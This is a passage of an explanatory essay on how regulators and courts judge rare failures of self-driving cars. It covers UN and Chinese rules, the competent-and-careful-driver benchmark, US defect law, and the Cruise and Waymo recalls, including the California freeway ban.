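|---|---|---|---|
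| UN Regulation No. 185 | Passed a UN vote in June 2026, not yet in force | No unreasonable safety risk, and at least the level of a competent and careful human driver | A government approval authority |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Passed the same vote; each country decides how to adopt it | The same | Depends on the country |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 | Detailed national requirements, based on the draft global regulation | The Chinese authorities |
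| US Motor Vehicle Safety Act | In force | No unreasonable risk to safety | The manufacturer |

The two UN texts have the same technical content but differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and EU members, and those countries recognise each other's approvals. The global regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each member of that group should start bringing the global regulation into national law or explain in writing why it cannot.

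The UN's vehicle forum voted for both on 24 June 2026. Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that both would take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

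Both texts rely more on audits, safety cases and monitoring after release than on pass/fail tests, as a Japanese delegate explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. An approval authority therefore has to judge the manufacturer's argument that a failure is rare enough to accept.

China's standard covers both self-driving cars that may ask a person to take over and those that need no one to do so. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a car that cannot continue must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China's delegate told a UN working group the national rules add more detailed provisions to the global draft.

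In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after release by investigating defects. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it and repair it free of charge. This is a recall, even if the repair is a software update. Two court decisions from the 1970s still shape the test for a safety defect. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal use. "Significant" meant more than negligible, and depended partly on how important the part was to safety. In 1977 the same court found an unreasonable risk in a steering part that broke mostly at parking speeds. Neither decision allows a manufacturer to excuse a bad part because other parts of the car are good.

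### What a competent and careful driver would do

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the two-part test is a central principle of the UN rules: a system must pose no unreasonable risk and match a competent and careful driver's level of safety. As in the EU's approval rules, the competent and careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The Scottish Law Commission, considering a standard for Britain, treated "as safe as a competent and careful driver" and "safer than the average human driver" as separate options.

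The comparison with careful drivers can use total collisions or individual situations, and an automated fleet can pass one and fail the other. Suppose careful drivers would have 20 collisions over a certain distance and the fleet has five, so it passes on total collisions. If one of the five is with a child getting off a school bus, and a careful driver would have stopped, the fleet fails the comparison for that situation.

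The UN rules do not specify which of the two applies. The draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the careful driver a "general concept". Manufacturers must explain how they apply it. They may use data on a population of drivers, a model of a reference driver or a description of how such a driver behaves, and the guidance does not favour any of these methods. It also cannot add a stricter duty, because its purpose is to explain the rules without introducing new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

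An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157, applies the comparison with a human driver to individual situations. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads without pedestrians. Its text, as published by MarkLines, requires the system to manage all situations, including failures. The regulation's guidance models a skilled driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If that driver would have avoided the collision, the system must avoid it too, even if it performs well in other situations.

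Waymo used a similar comparison after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The company said the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph, and an attentive driver in its model would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is evidence that the car reacted quickly, but the model starts when the child appears, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school. The result can therefore depend on how careful the reference driver is before the emergency.

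Other duties in the UN rules apply to each event. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, quotes two from the January 2026 draft, under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and "shall comply with traffic rules". On a literal reading, a car that illegally passes one stopped school bus has broken the rules even if it drives perfectly for the rest of the year.

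The Alliance supports the global regulation but objects to these absolute duties. It argues that no driving system can avoid every collision, because sensors get blocked and cars need distance to stop. It would prefer a duty to avoid unreasonable risk. It also believes the careful-driver test cannot currently be measured. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, partly agrees and wants objective criteria for deciding whether a car matches a careful driver. But it warns against accepting broad findings of "overall safety" in place of specific standards that regulators can enforce.

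### Cruise and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, drove into the back of a city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. Nobody was hurt. The bus, an articulated model with two sections joined by a flexible hinge, had just pulled out in front of the car.

According to Cruise, the car's software had detected both sections of the bus and predicted that the rear one would follow the front one. As the bus pulled out, the rear section blocked the car's view of the front section. The software kept reacting to the front section's predicted position, although the rear section was directly ahead and slowing down, and the car braked hard too late. A requirement on detection alone would not have caught this fault, because it was in the prediction.

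Cruise said it had found no other collision with this cause, and its fleet had driven more than a million miles without a driver. It changed the software within two days and then filed a recall for 300 vehicles. One minor collision was enough for a recall because every car had the same software and would have made the same mistake behind a bus that moved the same way.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

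The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, the earlier example of a severe but unlikely hazard, also belonged to Cruise. The crash happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. After first stopping, the car drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

Cruise's recall report attributed this to the collision detection software, which classified the impact as a side impact. Instead of staying where it was, the car pulled out of traffic, which would have been reasonable after a scrape along the door.

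Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 cars. If each had driven 100 miles a day, the fleet would have had one such collision every three and a half months at the higher rate, or every three years at the lower one.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the crash. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, since the company had not made clear to officials that the car had dragged the woman. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a regulator would treat a rare failure that the company had reported fully.

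Under the draft global regulation, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car that has been in a collision must remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent". Cruise's software detected the collision but misidentified its type, so this rule would probably have kept the car still. The Alliance objects that in many places nobody with that authority will arrive quickly. A rule written for one rare event can also increase the danger in another, for example when the car has stopped in a motorway lane.

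### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that had not done so. The school district in Austin, Texas, then listed 19 violations, including one that occurred while a student was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

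Waymo's safety chief described the problem as one of "appropriately slowing and stopping", which identifies the car's behaviour but not the cause. A car might pass a bus because its detector missed the lights, or because it detected them and stopped but then set off again too soon.

Waymo's 19 violations in Austin do not show how rare the failure was unless the number of stopped buses its cars met is also known. If the cars met 2,000, the failure rate would be about 1 in 100. If they met 200,000, it would be about 1 in 10,000. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven along with crashes, because a crash count alone is a poor measure of safety. For this hazard, the rate would need to be calculated per stopped bus met rather than per mile.

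Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and said it now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers. This may have been true, since people often pass school buses illegally, but a competent and careful driver does not. The school district counted at least five violations after the update. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles, which stayed in service.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had failed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Most of the violations the agency is examining happened after the company said it had deployed the repair.

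### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. The recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* gives two possible causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a perception failure, but the second can happen even when the software recognises the zone.

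These events were rare per mile driven. Waymo had recorded 127 million driverless miles by September 2025 and more than 270 million by June 2026, an average of about 16 million a month. Thirteen incidents in two months therefore work out to roughly one every 2.5 million miles. The rate per closure encountered must have been far higher, because most of those miles were on city streets.

Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and resumed the rides later in the summer. On 5 November three of its cars entered the same closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Potter (2026) recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three such mistakes in one closure would be very unlikely if each car independently made one every 2.5 million miles,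 but they are much less surprising when all three cars run the same software and encounter the same cones.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after incidents in construction zones. The incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV noted that the latest incidents followed both an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempted corrections. It will lift the ban once the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

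Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and the other over how they handle junctions where a person directs traffic. It had no remedy yet for the first. The second came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for that recall on 6 November.

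### The evidence on averages

Waymo had an unusually good crash record when California imposed the ban. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Waymo also puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Potter.

Waymo's own researchers produce these figures. According to their 2025 description of the method, they take the company's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and count crashes regardless of who caused them. They compare the crash rate per mile with the rate for human drivers in police records, matched for vehicle type, road type and location. Because people do not report every crash to the police, the researchers also adjust the human drivers' injury rate upwards, estimating that police records miss about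 a third of injury crashes.

That correction favours Waymo, but the result does not depend on it. If the corrected human rate is 100 crashes and Waymo's is 18, the uncorrected human rate is about 68, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer crashes. GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) reports that outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. The two percentages measure different kinds of crash, so they do not necessarily conflict.

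Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the US fatality rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. The record is also weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo began carrying passengers on them only in late 2025, in a few cities, and stopped for part of 2026.

More importantly, the average leaves out most of the failures that led to the recalls. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone or drives through an empty construction zone adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, so these incidents don't affect the 82% figure.

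Even a failure that injures people might barely change Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove, and Waymo had 180, a reduction of 82%. If Waymo's cars had also injured ten children beside school buses, in separate crashes, the reduction would be 81%.

### What the restrictions prove

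Despite its safety record, Waymo has faced two rounds of recalls over closed freeway lanes, a renewed inquiry involving school buses and a statewide freeway ban. This is good evidence that American regulators act on a specific failure without first asking whether the car prevents more harm than it causes. It also shows that they do not wait for an injury.

Waymo filed the recalls itself, and a spokesperson told Engadget, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, that the November recalls were "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety. No court had to decide whether 82% fewer injury crashes could make the remaining risk reasonable, so the recalls do not prove that the law forbids a company to rely on its average. A manufacturer might one day argue that the law allows this, although the decisions from the 1970s give that argument little support.

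A company's average safety record may also have affected how severely regulators responded. California barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on city streets, where most of its safety evidence comes from. Cruise lost all its driverless permits in the state. The difference could reflect Waymo's record or Cruise's failure to tell officials that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

The restrictions also do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, even on freeways. A recall establishes that a defect exists and needs repair, but it does not measure how many people the defect would have hurt or how many crashes the same cars avoided.

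### Duties after release

Most of these failures became known only after the cars were carrying passengers, so the duty to look for them matters as much as the duty to repair them. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developer to plan before release how to monitor a learned component in use, to find out whether the assumptions in the safety argument still hold. For example, a network may have learned to recognise road closures from images with a continuous row of cones. If road crews in another state leave wide gaps between cones, the developer should notice the difference, assess the risk and change the system if necessary.

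The draft UN rules require reporting as well as monitoring. Consumer Reports describes three levels of reporting: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the thresholds are too broad. One is whether somebody needed medical attention, which could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. Another is whether a tow truck removed the car, and a driverless car may need one after a light knock to a sensor.

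Those two thresholds can also miss failures. A car that passes a stopped school bus, for example, usually injures nobody and doesn't need towing. The company would have to include such failures in its reports on wider trends, which it can do only if it recognises them.

American reporting has the same gap, because its crash-reporting rule does not cover violations without a crash. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, and in May 2026 it moved to reinstate this collection with changes (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). In Austin the evidence came from the school district, whose buses carry cameras, but few wheelchair users or road workers have cameras recording the cars that pass them.

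Regulators are also looking for measures that give a warning before anybody is hurt. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on two of them, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision, tested on American recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance scored 0.883 and time 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The score for distance means that it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But both measures would miss the failure of a car alone in a closed lane until a worker or a truck was in its way, because until then the car has plenty of distance ahead of it.

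After a failure, the developer has to find its cause. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from SAE, the engineering society, that would clarify this duty for testing before approval. If the driving system contributed to a collision, the manufacturer would have to show how it had dealt with the causes. Causes are easier to find in a case like Cruise's bus collision, where engineers could identify a wrong prediction, than in a single network that turns images into steering. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether such end-to-end systems need their own rules, partly because investigators may not be able to reconstruct why a car acted as it did.

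Retraining a network also creates a new version of the system. A UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs bars regulated safety systems from learning on the road. It requires the manufacturer to verify and validate each retrained version, which must then go through a new assessment and a controlled software update. If the assessment takes months, cars may keep a known flaw for that long after the developer has a fix.

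In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its data, training and tests, so that they would not have to reapprove each model update. That would allow repairs as fast as Cruise's two-day update for articulated buses. The school-bus violations after Waymo's update suggest, however, that a company can believe it has repaired a failure when it has not. A compromise would be to let companies release repairs quickly but require them to report, within a fixed time, how often the same failure still occurs.

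NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on work zones and interactions with emergency responders, two of the situations in which Waymo's cars failed. The comment period runs until July 2027.

### Whether regulators overreact to vivid events

Critics of this kind of enforcement can argue that it follows public attention more than risk. One passenger told CBS that he expected to die as his Waymo sped through a construction zone with police behind it, and footage of the car that tried to pass the highway patrol spread widely. Ordinary crashes by human drivers get far less attention. If a ban moves passengers from a safer car to a more dangerous one, it may injure more people than it protects.

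Whether it does depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. Suppose the freeway pause shifts a million miles of travel a month to human drivers, who have one injury crash per million miles on those roads. If Waymo's 82% reduction also applies there, the pause causes about 0.8 extra injury crashes a month. In April and May, Waymo's cars entered closures about 6.5 times a month, so the pause would prevent as many injury crashes as it causes if one in eight of those entries would have hurt somebody.

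None of the 16 entries in the June recall notice and the November order caused harm. Even if the entries were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of harm as high as one in six. On these figures, the ban could have either effect.

A defense of the ban need not assume that it saves lives on balance. The 82% figure comes mostly from city streets, so Waymo has not shown that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. The danger also falls largely on road workers, who do not benefit from the ride. Waymo had already told regulators about this failure, changed its software and returned to freeways before its cars did it again. This is a reason to doubt the next repair until Waymo has tested it, however rarely the failure occurs.

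The critics have a stronger case when a regulator stops much more driving than the failure affects. A ban on all of Waymo's driving would also have stopped its city service, where there is good evidence of fewer injuries. Limiting the ban to freeways avoided most of that loss, and Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.
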